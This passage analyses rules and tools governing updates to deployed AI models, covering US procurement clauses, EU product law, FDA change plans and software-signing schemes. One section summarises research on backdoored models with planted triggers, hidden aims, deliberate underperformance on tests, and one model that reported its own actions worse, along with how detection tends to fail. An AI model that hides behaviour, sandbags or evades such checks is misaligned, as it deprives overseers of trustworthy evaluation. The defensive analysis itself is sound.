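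GSA's final definition of a subcontractor leaves another gap because it covers only companies that process, transmit or handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach during the summer, writing that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", as Will reported. The approach works well for protecting data but less well for updates. A developer that trains each new version but never sees an agency's prompts seems to have no direct duty under the clause to explain what it changed. The main contractor remains responsible, but it may know no more about the changes than the agency does.

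### Refusals and suspension

In its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), GSA sought a licence to use AI "for any lawful Government purpose" and proposed barring the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the draft as following the government's public break with Anthropic. In June GSA narrowed the licence to the work described in each contract but kept the rule on refusals.

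GSA said that neither draft required a vendor to retrain the model or alter its weights. A vendor would have had to switch off a filter that enforced its own policy, but could have left in place a refusal that the model had learned in training. Users might not have been able to tell which of the two had caused a refusal.

In the final clause, GSA asks contractors to use reasonable efforts to make models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. GSA dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles", but the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she did not know exactly what the phrase meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, thought the final version was much better but said it left an official some room to force a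 vendor into a decision. An agency that may suspend a model at any time can pressure the vendor over its safeguards, even without a formal right to choose them.

GSA contracts limit a vendor's freedom to suspend service. GSA's standard terms for commercial products have long barred vendors from revoking or suspending the government's rights on their own initiative, except as the contract allows. A vendor that thinks an agency has broken the contract must keep performing while it pursues a claim. GSA's AI clause also overrides conflicting terms of service, according to the alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. If a vendor's usual terms let it close any account immediately, that right would probably not apply under a GSA contract.

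This protects an agency from a sudden cut-off during a dispute, but it could cause delays if criminals steal the agency's API key. The vendor needs to block the key within minutes, without first having to establish that the contract allows it. To avoid this problem, the contract could let the vendor cancel a compromised key at once, as long as it issues a new one and keeps the agency's other access open.

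### What OMB and FedRAMP add

OMB's memoranda are instructions to agencies, so they bind vendors only through agency contracts. In M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (April 2025), OMB told agencies to have vendors notify them before adding new AI features or components to a system already under contract, but didn't specify how many days' notice to give. Agencies must also remain able to test and monitor what they buy, and avoid terms that make it hard to change supplier. The memorandum has applied to new solicitations since autumn 2025, but it excludes AI that forms part of a national security system, so it doesn't cover the Pentagon's most sensitive uses.

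OMB followed this in December 2025 with M-26-04, which carries out an executive order against ideological bias in AI models. According to Crowell & Moring, the memorandum imposes transparency, documentation and disclosure duties and directs agencies to revise their procurement policies. OMB gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to do so. Agencies must request documents that include the vendor's acceptable use policy and a model or system card. An agency can learn from these documents what limits the vendor has set, but the memorandum does not give it control over those limits.

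FedRAMP's rules on changes focus on security. Under its older process, a cloud provider needed an agency's approval before making a significant change. In 2025 FedRAMP introduced a faster, initially optional alternative under which providers mostly notify agencies instead of waiting for approval. Providers can make routine changes without notice. They report moderate ("adaptive") changes within ten business days after finishing them. For the largest ("transformative") changes, they give notice of their plans at least 30 business days ahead and let agencies opt out where feasible.

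FedRAMP's examples of a transformative change include a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, such as by sending it to another company. Replacing a model with a better one inside the same service would probably fall into a lower category, even if it changed half the answers, because the data goes to the same place and the security controls stay the same. A provider can therefore satisfy FedRAMP without giving warning of a change that matters a great deal to users, which adds to the value of GSA's testing period.

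### The Pentagon's 30-day target

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026) set the goal of being able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. Hegseth also told officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts within 180 days, a period that ended in early July 2026, and to use models free of vendor policies that might limit lawful military uses. A new board can waive internal requirements that slow the work, unless a statute imposes them. The memorandum directs the Department's own staff and affects vendors through contracts.

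The table compares the four. The GSA column describes the final clause, together with GSA's standard commercial terms on suspension.

| Question | GSA clause | OMB memoranda | FedRAMP change notices | Pentagon strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the vendor announce a model change? | Yes, if it replaces a model or makes safeguards or performance materially worse | Yes, if it adds AI features or components | Depends on the effect on security | Sets no duty |
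| How far ahead? | 30 days' access to a major new version, 15 to a minor one, on reasonable efforts; other notices within 7 days after the vendor identifies the change | Beforehand, with no fixed period | 30 business days before the largest changes; up to 10 after moderate ones | Sets no period |
| May the buyer test or refuse it? | May test the live system and suspend use | Must be able to test and monitor | May opt out of the largest changes where feasible | Sets no separate right; the aim is fast adoption |
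| Who sets the safeguards? | Vendor, subject to duties on accuracy and to government tests | Vendor, which must disclose its policies | Not covered | Department decides which lawful uses to allow |
| May the vendor suspend service? | Only as the contract allows | No specific rule | Not covered | No specific rule |
| How quickly must new models arrive? | No deadline | No deadline | No deadline | Within 30 days of public release |

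GSA and the Pentagon both set 30-day periods, but for different purposes. During GSA's period, the old model should stay available while the agency tests its successor. Hegseth's period limits how long the Pentagon should wait for a new model after its public release. A vendor could satisfy both by delivering the new model 20 days after release and keeping the old one available for another 30 days.

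The two aims conflict when approval takes longer than the target allows. FedRAMP's longest notice period is 30 business days, or 42 calendar days. If the Department applied it and the vendor gave notice on the day of public release, the model would arrive 12 days after Hegseth's 30-day target. The Department's own security approvals for classified systems may be faster or slower, but they have to fit into the same 30 days. If they take three weeks, about nine days remain for testing whether the model does the work well.

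Speed matters because new models are often much more capable, and a military that takes a year to approve each one will fall behind an opponent that takes a month. The D.C. Circuit majority had a similar concern when it ruled against Anthropic. But a fast schedule leaves less time to find new refusals and negative flips, and much less time to look for sabotage. Hegseth accepted this tradeoff in the memorandum, writing that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

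That position is hard to reconcile with government lawyers' later argument to the California court that the Department could not reliably find changes a developer had hidden in a new model. If the lawyers are right, a target of 30 days from public release increases the Department's exposure to every supplier. They could reply that this is why the Department needs suppliers it trusts, but even a trusted supplier can make an honest mistake or have an intruder in its systems.

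Frequent releases also take up testers' time. An agency that gave a 30-day trial to each of the three models OpenAI put behind "chat-latest" between August and November 2026 would have needed up to 90 days of testing. Preparing tests in advance is the easiest partial remedy. Zava writes that without a customer's own tests, "an evaluation window is just a countdown". An agency with a few hundred saved cases can get a first result on the day a new model arrives, then use the remaining time to investigate the failures.

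Special contract terms can leave the government with older models. BSA warned that the June draft, which would give the government ownership of customised work, might push contractors into building separate government products that they would update less often. BSA was arguing about intellectual property and had a commercial reason to predict delay. Requiring a vendor to keep an old version running or remove a filter for one buyer could have the same effect, since the vendor would have to maintain a product that its other customers do not use.

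### OpenAI's and Google's Pentagon terms

OpenAI and Google both accepted broad military use in their Pentagon agreements but handled these questions differently. OpenAI published an account of its agreement for classified work, with extracts from the contract, in late February 2026 and amended it in early March. Google has not published its contract, so its terms below come from an April 2026 report by the news site The Information.

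OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and keeps control of its safeguards. It does not supply models without safety training, and its employees with security clearances stay involved. The Department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but the contract adds limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, most of them tied to existing laws and Department policies. OpenAI says that a later change in the law would not loosen these limits because they refer to the rules as they stood when it signed.

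OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Department violated the terms, as with any contract. The published extracts do not make clear what would happen if one of OpenAI's classifiers blocked a request that the Department considered lawful. The Department could cite its right to use the system for all lawful purposes, and OpenAI could cite its discretion over safeguards.

Google reportedly agreed to "any lawful government purpose" as well. The contract states that the system is not intended for, and should not be used for, domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. The statement about surveillance and weapons therefore looks more like a shared expectation than a limit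 Google could enforce, although a court might read it differently.

Google described the arrangement as API access to its commercial models, including on Google's own infrastructure. That wording does not make clear how much of the system Google operates on classified networks. Where Google manages the machines, it can change the model and its filters directly. If the Department uses Google's disconnected appliance, the Department installs the updates, and Google's position is closer to Anthropic's.

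### Operating the safeguards or handing over the model

A vendor that keeps running its own safeguards has much more control after delivery than one that hands over a fixed model. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic both decide that their models should stop answering a certain kind of surveillance request. OpenAI can change a classifier, and the next such request may fail. Anthropic would need a new version of Claude Gov, which the Department could decline to install.

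OpenAI may also learn more than Anthropic about how the Department uses its model. A classifier has to examine a request to block it, so OpenAI might notice a forbidden pattern of use, depending on which records the Department lets it see. Anthropic cannot see Claude Gov's prompts, so it would probably learn of a breach from an official, a contractor or a newspaper.

The vendors rank differently by contractual rights than by technical control. Anthropic insisted on two prohibitions that applied even to lawful uses, while OpenAI accepted all lawful purposes and tied most of its limits to the law. Anthropic therefore claimed a broader right to refuse uses, but had weaker means of enforcing it. Google may have technical control comparable to OpenAI's, but it reportedly must adjust filters at the government's request, which gives the government much of that control. A vendor that operates a safeguard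 can change it, but the contract determines who decides on the changes.

The Pentagon's preference for OpenAI over Anthropic therefore makes more sense as a judgment about which company would cooperate than as one about technical control. A vendor that has agreed to lawful uses and runs its own classifiers can also correct a mistaken refusal within hours. If a fixed model wrongly refuses a task, a commander may have to wait for a new version or use another supplier's model.

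## Rules that require or pre-approve updates: the Cyber Resilience Act and FDA change plans

Contract terms like GSA's bind only the parties that sign them. European Union product law requires companies that sell connected software there to be able to repair it after the sale. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve some future updates to medical AI before the manufacturer has built them.

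### The duty to supply updates

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers software and hardware that connect to a device or network. It requires manufacturers to fix security flaws without delay and distribute the fixes securely, normally for free. A government order ended Kaspersky's update channel in the US, but manufacturers will generally need such a channel to sell covered products in the EU.

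Manufacturers must turn on automatic updates by default where they suit the product. Users must be able to turn them off easily and to postpone an update. The rule on automatic updates exempts components meant for other products and products whose users would not expect automatic updates, such as industrial systems that an update could interrupt. Manufacturers must still offer those users the fix, but the users decide when to install it. This division seems sensible because many households never install updates by hand, while an airline affected by the CrowdStrike outage has good reason to test them first.

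A manufacturer must also supply security fixes separately from new functions where this is technically feasible, so that customers can get a fix without accepting other changes. Separating them is easy enough when the fix is to a filter around an AI model, but hard when it changes the model's weights. For example, retraining a model so that hidden text on a web page can no longer cause it to leak files may also change its other behaviour. The developer could plausibly argue that separating the fix from those changes was not feasible.

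These duties last for a support period that must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the expected use is shorter. The manufacturer must state the end date at the time of purchase and keep each security update available for at least ten years.

Five years is a long time to support an AI model. Anthropic, for comparison, promises customers of its hosted models 60 days' notice of retirement. But a developer covered by the Act would not necessarily have to patch the same model for that long. After a major change, a manufacturer may fix flaws in only the latest version, if users of older versions can get it free and don't have to pay to adapt their hardware or software. A new model that needed bigger servers would fail this condition. It is less clear whether the cost of rewriting and retesting a customer's instructions counts.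 If it does not, the duty to supply fixes could push customers onto new models sooner, because only the latest model would get them.

The manufacturer must also draw up an SBOM that lists at least the components the product uses directly. Authorities can ask to see it, but the manufacturer does not have to publish it, so a customer that wants to compare two versions of the product may have to negotiate for their SBOMs.

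Most of the Act, including the duties on updates, applies from December 11, 2027. The first European technical standard to support it is already out, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. Duties to report security problems have applied since September 11, 2026, even for products that were on sale before the Act. A manufacturer that learns of a severe incident, or of a flaw that attackers are exploiting, must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

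One example of a severe incident in the Act is an attacker putting malicious code into the channel for security updates. Under the Act, SolarWinds would have had one day to report the attack on Orion, but that day would have started only when FireEye told the company about the backdoor, long after the first tainted update.

### Which AI products the Act covers

The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, the Act applies to software that users download, install or otherwise run on their own systems, but usually not to software that runs remotely. It would therefore normally cover a customer-run model sold to a European company, but not a hosted model that customers reach only through a website or an API.

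The Cyber Resilience Act covers remote software if a product cannot perform one of its functions without it and the product's manufacturer designed it or had it designed. A chatbot's phone app, for example, does very little without its hosted model. If one company makes both, the Act probably covers the model when people use it through the app, but not when they use it through a website.

Suppose the bank offers its Relay assistant in a phone app that uses the hosted version of Relay. The bank would be responsible for the app's security, but Relay's developer, an independent company, would probably have no duty under the Act to repair the model. A separate EU directive on network security applies to larger cloud providers.

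Downloadable weights are harder to classify. The Act does not treat free and open-source software as a commercial product if its publisher makes no money from it. To qualify, software needs openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, but some well-known "open" models come with restrictions. It is also uncertain whether weights are software. The Act defines software as "computer code". The March 2026 draft of *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) explains this as source code or machine code. Weights are neither, although a package that combines them with a program to run them would contain software. The European Commission may issue further guidance on how the Act fits with the EU's AI Act.

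The Act excludes medical devices and cars, which have their own rules, and products made only for defence or national security. It would therefore not cover a European equivalent of Claude Gov.

Even for a covered product, the duty to supply fixes applies only to cybersecurity vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". A flaw that lets someone trick an AI agent into handing over passwords would qualify, but GPT-4o's flattery almost certainly would not, because it harmed users without any attacker. A developer could therefore leave such a fault unfixed without breaking this law.

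### Updates that create a new product

Under EU law, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the product's intended purpose or affects its compliance with the security requirements, for example by adding a risk that the manufacturer had not considered. The manufacturer must then assess the product's security again as if it were new. A security fix that only reduces risk is not a substantial modification.

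An update's effect on risk matters more than its size. In one example from the European Commission's draft, a dashboard that displays data from factory machines becomes a new product when an update lets it control them. Even a "remember me" button can be a substantial modification, because it stores login tokens that someone could steal. By contrast, a messaging app can add group chat without a new assessment if its manufacturer planned the feature and covered its risks from the start.

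This is a weak kind of pre-approval, since a manufacturer that plans ahead can release fairly large changes without repeating the assessment. But the manufacturer writes the risk assessment, and for most products no outside body checks it before sale. The AI Act has a closer equivalent for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider specified in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

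### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also lets national authorities order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous AI system. The European Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a binding promise from the developer to reduce the risk.

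Withdrawal means stopping further supply. A recall of an AI system aims to have users return it or take it out of service, or to disable it.

The EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act took effect on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. They postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. They did not postpone the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, which began on August 2, 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

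The developer of a hosted model can recall it by switching it off. If customers run the model themselves, the developer may have no access to the installed copies, but it knows who its customers are and can tell them to stop using it.

A developer that has released downloadable weights can take down its own copy, ask sites that host models to do the same, and publish a warning. It cannot disable copies that people already have. Google, for example, could not do this when it removed Gemma from AI Studio. Authorities can do somewhat more, because the AI Act also applies to businesses that use AI. A national authority could require a European hospital or bank to stop using a dangerous system built on the weights, much as the US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies in October 2026 to remove DeepSeek's products.

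A recall of weights would therefore work best on organisations that obey the law and whose use the authorities can discover. It would have hardly any effect on a criminal with a copy on a private server. A recall would still be worthwhile if a hidden fault might harm the model's own users, since most of them would want to know about it. If the danger were deliberate misuse, the Commission would have to act before the developer published the weights.

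### Liability for products the manufacturer still controls

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It lets injured people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software, including cloud-based AI systems, counts as a product, so the Directive can apply to hosted models that fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

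A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. Under the Directive, it loses this defence if the defect came from software within its control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates, even if the manufacturer never does so, so post-delivery control is itself a source of legal responsibility.

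If an update to a hosted model caused it to give a user dangerous medical advice, the developer could not escape liability by showing that the model was safe when the user signed up. The developer would have a better defence if a customer running its own copy had refused a safety update, because installing the update was beyond the developer's control.

A company can't lawfully reduce its liability by giving up the update channel for a product under the Cyber Resilience Act during the support period, because it must be able to supply security fixes. The two laws work well together in this case. They leave a larger gap for weights that a developer publishes free and outside any commercial activity, since the Directive excludes such free and open-source software.

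Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, mainly for death, injury, and damage to private property or data. A bank whose assistant invented refund rules after an update would have to rely on its contract.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Medical device manufacturers generally need a new FDA review before they change a device significantly. For AI, this could mean a review for each major retraining. McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its application and, if the FDA authorises the plan, make the changes in it without further submissions.

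The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that FDA guidance is not legally binding, but once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer must follow that plan to use this route.

When the FDA approves a change plan, it approves a procedure for producing later versions of a device without having seen any of them. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* describes the plan's three parts. The manufacturer first lists the specific modifications it expects to make. It then sets out a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, including how it will collect data and what results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

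### Two retrainings of one device

Suppose a company sells software that reads chest X-rays of adults and alerts a radiologist to a possible collapsed lung. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from the FDA. The authorised version finds 930 of the 1,000 collapsed lungs in a test set, a sensitivity of 93%. It correctly clears 1,800 of 2,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung, a specificity of 90%.

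The plan lets the company retrain the model on images from more makes of X-ray machine, but not change which patients the device is for, what it detects, or how doctors use the alert. The main risk is that the model might get worse on the original makes while improving on the added ones, so the protocol has a separate limit for each make.

A test result depends partly on which X-rays happen to be in the test set. For sensitivity and specificity, the protocol therefore uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, calculated approximately as

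*L* = *p* − 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *p* is the share of X-rays the model got right and *n* is the number tested. The table shows two retrained versions. Both were tested on the same X-rays of adults as the original.

| Requirement | Limit in the plan | Version A: new machines | Version B: new machines and children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Adults only | Adults | Adults and children |
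| Sensitivity | *L* at least 91% | 94%, *L* = 92.5% | 95%, *L* = 93.6% |
| Specificity | *L* at least 88% | 91%, *L* = 89.7% | 92%, *L* = 90.8% |
| Lowest sensitivity on any make of machine | At least 90% | 91% | 92% |
| Collapsed lungs that the old version found and the new one misses | At most 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Result | | Release under the plan | New FDA review |

Version A meets every limit. It misses 15 collapsed lungs that the old version detected, but it detects 25 that the old version missed, so the total detected rises from 930 to 940. The company records the results, updates the instructions for users and releases the new version without another submission.

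Version B scores better throughout but still needs a new review because the company wants to offer it for children. The FDA authorised the plan for adults. The test set contains no children, whose X-rays look different, so the high scores are no evidence that the device is safe for them. Even for adults, the company could release a version trained on children's images only if its plan allowed that training.

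A retrained model can also stay within the description but fail the tests. If a new version found 925 collapsed lungs, *L* would be 90.9%, just under the limit, and the company couldn't release it under the plan. That version might be no worse than the original, since a difference of five cases in 1,000 could easily be chance. The company could train another version, but if it kept testing new ones on the same X-rays, one would eventually pass by luck. A good protocol would limit how often the company can reuse the test set.

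### Pre-approval for general-purpose models

An image-reading device has a fixed job, and experts can usually agree on the correct reading of an image. People use a general-purpose model for programming, legal advice, companionship and many other things its developer did not plan for. A regulator could still ask the developer for a change plan, but deciding what the plan should contain would be much harder.

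The best argument against pre-approval is that nobody could usefully describe the modifications in advance. Developers release new models largely because those models can do things the old ones could not, so a plan would often leave out the most important changes. Even narrow retraining can have broad effects. Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code also changed its behavior on unrelated tasks.

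Adding more tests to the protocol does not fully solve this. If a plan had limits for 200 behaviours, each with a 5% chance of failing an unchanged model, that model would fail about ten of them. The developer would have to loosen the limits or explain away the failures, and either would make it easier for a real fault to get through. A strict plan could also delay an urgent repair, though a regulator could make an exception for emergencies.

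The best argument in favour is that a plan could set limits on harm without specifying the uses. For example, it could cap how often a new version lies about what it has done or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. Those behaviours are dangerous whether the user is a programmer or a travel agent. OpenAI made a similar judgment when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become worse at reporting its actions and asking permission.

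Testing a model on text also costs less than testing one on X-rays, which radiologists have to label. If a model passes all of 3,000 independent tests, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If a regulator rejected change plans as too incomplete, developers might keep releasing updates that no outsider had approved rather than submit every update for full review.

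Pre-approval looks useful as a minimum safety standard for general-purpose models, but a new model that meets the standard could still fail in untested uses. Pre-approval suits smaller changes better, such as updates to a filter with a defined purpose.

Change plans best suit products built on a general-purpose model, because those products have narrower uses than the model itself. The bank could write a plan for its Relay assistant that allowed new versions of the model only if they passed tests on refunds and account security. A medical company could do the same for a device that drafts X-ray reports, but the device would need to use a pinned version of the underlying model. If the developer could replace the model behind a general name such as "relay-latest", the device might change before the company had run any of the tests in its plan.

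If the developer retired the pinned version and the replacement failed the company's tests, the company could not release it under the plan, and the authorised device might have no model to run on.

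## Ways to limit an update channel, and when to accept an update

A customer still needs to know that the model it receives is the one the developer meant to send, even if it has a contractual right to test new models or a regulator has approved its change plan. Software engineers have built tools for this, and most also work for AI models. Each tool addresses only some of the four harms an update channel can cause: takeover by an outsider, accidental faults, hostile use by the developer, and the withholding of repairs or access.

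### Signatures that survive a stolen key

Many update systems used to trust a single signing key, so anyone who controlled it could send malicious software to every user. In August 2008, for example, an intruder used Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Red Hat believed the intruder never obtained the key, but the company had no secure way to make customers' machines reject the signed files. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes this case and presents The Update Framework (TUF), which is designed to protect users even when an attacker has some of the keys.

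The Update Framework (TUF) divides signing among four roles with separate keys, and its *Roles and metadata* explains what each role signs. The table's last column assumes that a thief has enough of a role's keys to sign as that role and can also answer customers' requests for updates.

| Role | What it signs | What a thief could do with this role alone |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys for every role, and how many signatures each role needs | Replace the other keys and send malicious updates |
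| Targets | The approved files, with their sizes and hashes | Nothing immediately |
| Snapshot | The current version of each file list, so that nobody can mix old lists with new ones | Nothing immediately |
| Timestamp | A short-lived notice of the latest snapshot | Hide new updates for a limited time |

Without the root keys, a thief needs the keys of all three other roles to send a malicious update. The developer can therefore store the root keys offline and keep the timestamp key on an online server, where it is easier to steal but a thief can do little damage with it alone.

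A role can also require several signatures. Suppose each key has a 1 in 50 chance of being stolen in a year. If the role needs signatures from three of five keys, a thief must steal three keys, and the yearly risk falls to about 1 in 13,000. This assumes the thefts are independent. If all five keys are on one server, a single break-in could expose them all.

Expiry dates help against a freeze attack, in which someone keeps telling a customer's computer that no new update exists. The last timestamp the computer received soon expires, so it can tell that something is wrong, although it still doesn't have the update. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls the regular renewal of timestamps by far the most controversial part of TUF and the threat it addresses "pretty narrow". Expiry dates also can't reveal that the developer is withholding a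 fix, because the developer can keep signing new notices that nothing has changed.

TUF also makes computers reject any list older than one they have already seen. This stops an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw, but the developer can still roll back a bad release by signing a new list that names the old model as current. An attacker can exploit this rule by setting the version number so high that every genuine update afterwards looks old, which The Update Framework's *Security* calls a fast-forward attack.

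Samuel and colleagues assume that the developer's processes for managing its software are secure. TUF would have delivered SolarWinds' backdoor to customers, because the company itself approved the file.

### Build records, model signatures and public logs

SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, covers the build step. Google started it, and the Open Source Security Foundation now maintains it. Under SLSA, a build service records which source code it used, which instructions it ran and the hash of the result. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted build service signs it. At the third, the service must also prevent builds from interfering with one another and prevent the instructions it runs from accessing its signing key.

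In-toto covers the whole chain of production. A project's owner signs a plan that names each step, who may carry it out and which files pass to the next one. Whoever performs a step signs a record of its inputs and outputs, and customers can check that the records fit together. The plan can also require two parties to perform the same step and get the same result, which would expose a file swapped during a build if the build is reproducible.

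For an AI model, the steps might be initial training, further training, safety testing and release. The records could show whether the safety testers examined the same weights the developer released. If the developer compressed the model after the tests, the hashes would differ, and a customer could ask whether anyone had tested the compressed version. The records can't prove that the training run did what the developer says, since outsiders have no practical way to repeat it.

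Model signing protects a model's finished files. A large model usually has many, including weights, settings and the list of tokens it can read. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of a tool for signing these files. The tool calculates a hash for every file and signs the full list of hashes, so a customer can detect a changed settings file as easily as changed weights.

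A public log is a list of releases that anyone can read and that the operator can only add to. Hashes link the entries, so if the operator changed or deleted an old one, the log would no longer match the hashes that outsiders had saved. If customers' machines refuse any version missing from the log, nobody, including a thief or a developer under government pressure, can send one customer a special version without publishing its hash where others can see it.

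Apple uses such a log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for its phones. A phone sends requests only to servers whose hardware can prove they are running software from the log. A similar arrangement could let the bank check which version of a hosted Relay it was using, though the bank would have to trust the hardware. A log is little help if the same sabotaged model goes to everyone and misbehaves for only one customer.

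### Staged release and customer approval

In a staged release, the developer sends an update to perhaps 1% of users, watches for problems, and then extends it to the rest. This works well for faults as obvious as CrowdStrike's crash, but subtler ones can get through. If a new model spoils one conversation in 1,000, a trial of 50,000 conversations will include about 50 bad ones, but the developer will notice only if users complain or its monitoring looks for that fault. A staged release also delays repairs for the users who get the update last, so developers have reason to release urgent fixes faster.

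Customer approval means that an update goes into use only after the customer has tested it. In case the tests miss something, the customer also needs to keep the old model as a fallback, along with the instructions, filters and settings that worked with it. The customer should practise restoring them before an emergency, because the new version might save conversations in a format the old one can't read. A fallback on the customer's own servers also helps if the developer ends the service, as long as the licence allows its use. For a hosted model, the fallback has to come from another supplier, because otherwise the developer could cut off both the current model and the fallback.

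| Limit | Takeover | Accidental fault | Hostile developer | Withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Update Framework | Strong against stolen keys | No help | No help, unless an outsider must also sign | Detects an outsider blocking updates |
| SLSA and in-toto | Can expose tampering between steps | Help trace the cause | Little help | No help |
| Model signing | Detects altered files | Detects damaged files | No help | No help |
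| Public log | Exposes a special version for one customer | No help | Exposes a special version for one customer | Shows when releases stopped |
| Staged release | Limits the spread of visible attacks | Limits the spread of visible faults | Little help | No help |
| Approval and fallback | Partial | Strong for faults the tests cover | Works for open changes, poorly for hidden ones | Keeps a customer-run copy working |

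### One update to Relay

Suppose the bank runs Relay on its own servers and all these measures are in place when version 3.1 arrives. The developer's records show that its safety testers examined the finished weights. Three of the developer's five release managers sign the list that marks 3.1 as approved, and the developer adds the version to a public log. The bank's computer checks the log and the signatures, then downloads the model. One file has the wrong hash because a download server held a damaged copy, so the computer downloads it again.

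The bank then tests both versions on 600 saved questions. Version 3.0 answers 570 correctly and version 3.1 answers 576. But version 3.1 gets 14 questions wrong that version 3.0 got right, and three of those wrong answers contain a made-up refund rule. The bank adds an instruction to quote the help article whenever a customer asks about refunds, repeats the tests, and releases version 3.1 to 5% of its customers. After a week without problems, it moves all customers to version 3.1 and keeps version 3.0 for 90 days.

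If the developer had trained 3.1 to misbehave only when a customer used a certain rare phrase, the bank's tests would probably have missed it. Every signature, hash and log entry would still have been valid, because the cryptographic checks prove which model arrived, but not that it behaves as promised.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Government lawyers argued in Anthropic's case that the Pentagon could not solve this problem by testing. Researchers study the problem by hiding a behaviour in a model and asking others to find it. Tests that rely only on a model's answers have done poorly. In a 2023 competition, the organisers told teams which outputs they had hidden in a language model and asked for the phrases that produced them. The best teams recovered about 16% of the phrases, roughly as many as a simple guessing method. A real customer would find this harder because it wouldn't know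 which outputs to look for.

Access to a model's weights and training data helps investigators find hidden aims. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and had four teams investigate it. The three teams with the weights and training data found the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, and it failed. The experiment used a single model whose aim affected many of its answers, and the teams knew they were looking for a problem. A rarer behaviour would probably be much harder to find.

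The highest detection figure comes from reading a model's internal activity while it answers. In 2024, Anthropic researchers built a simple classifier that separated harmful responses from ordinary ones in models with planted triggers. Its AUC was above 99%, where guessing would give 50%. But the classifier works only when the trigger is present, so it would be more useful for monitoring a model in use than for testing an update before accepting it.

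Hidden abilities are also difficult to detect. In a 2025 exercise by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests, and another team could not reliably tell which ones. A little further training brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some of the other models, causing false alarms. In 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner that searches a model's weights for planted triggers. It works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and it needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model can't use it.

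None of these results measures the chance of catching a real saboteur, because researchers planted all the behaviours. A competent saboteur could also test the model against the published detection methods before releasing it. If the bank is seriously worried about sabotage, it would probably gain more by requiring staff to approve every refund than by doubling the number of test questions.

### How long other people need to find a bad update

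A customer that waits a few days before installing an update gives others time to find problems with it. In November 2025, the programmer William Woodruff argued for waiting. He examined ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 on open-source software, including the XZ Utils backdoor (Brockmeier, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*, 2026). In eight of the ten, attackers had less than a week to do damage (Nesbitt, *Package managers need to cool down*, 2026). Woodruff estimated that waiting a week or two would cut exposure by 80–90%.

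Some attacks end much sooner. Schneider's *Dependency cooldowns* describes malicious versions of Nx, a programming tool, that were available for only four to five hours in August 2025. Thousands of developers had passwords and other secrets stolen in that time. Waiting a day to install new versions would have protected them.

Ten attacks are a small sample, and Woodruff could include only attacks that somebody had found. SolarWinds' customers would have had to wait more than eight months for the attack to be discovered. The security company Datadog points out that waiting also does little about accidental security flaws in the new version, since these can remain undiscovered long after any waiting period ends.

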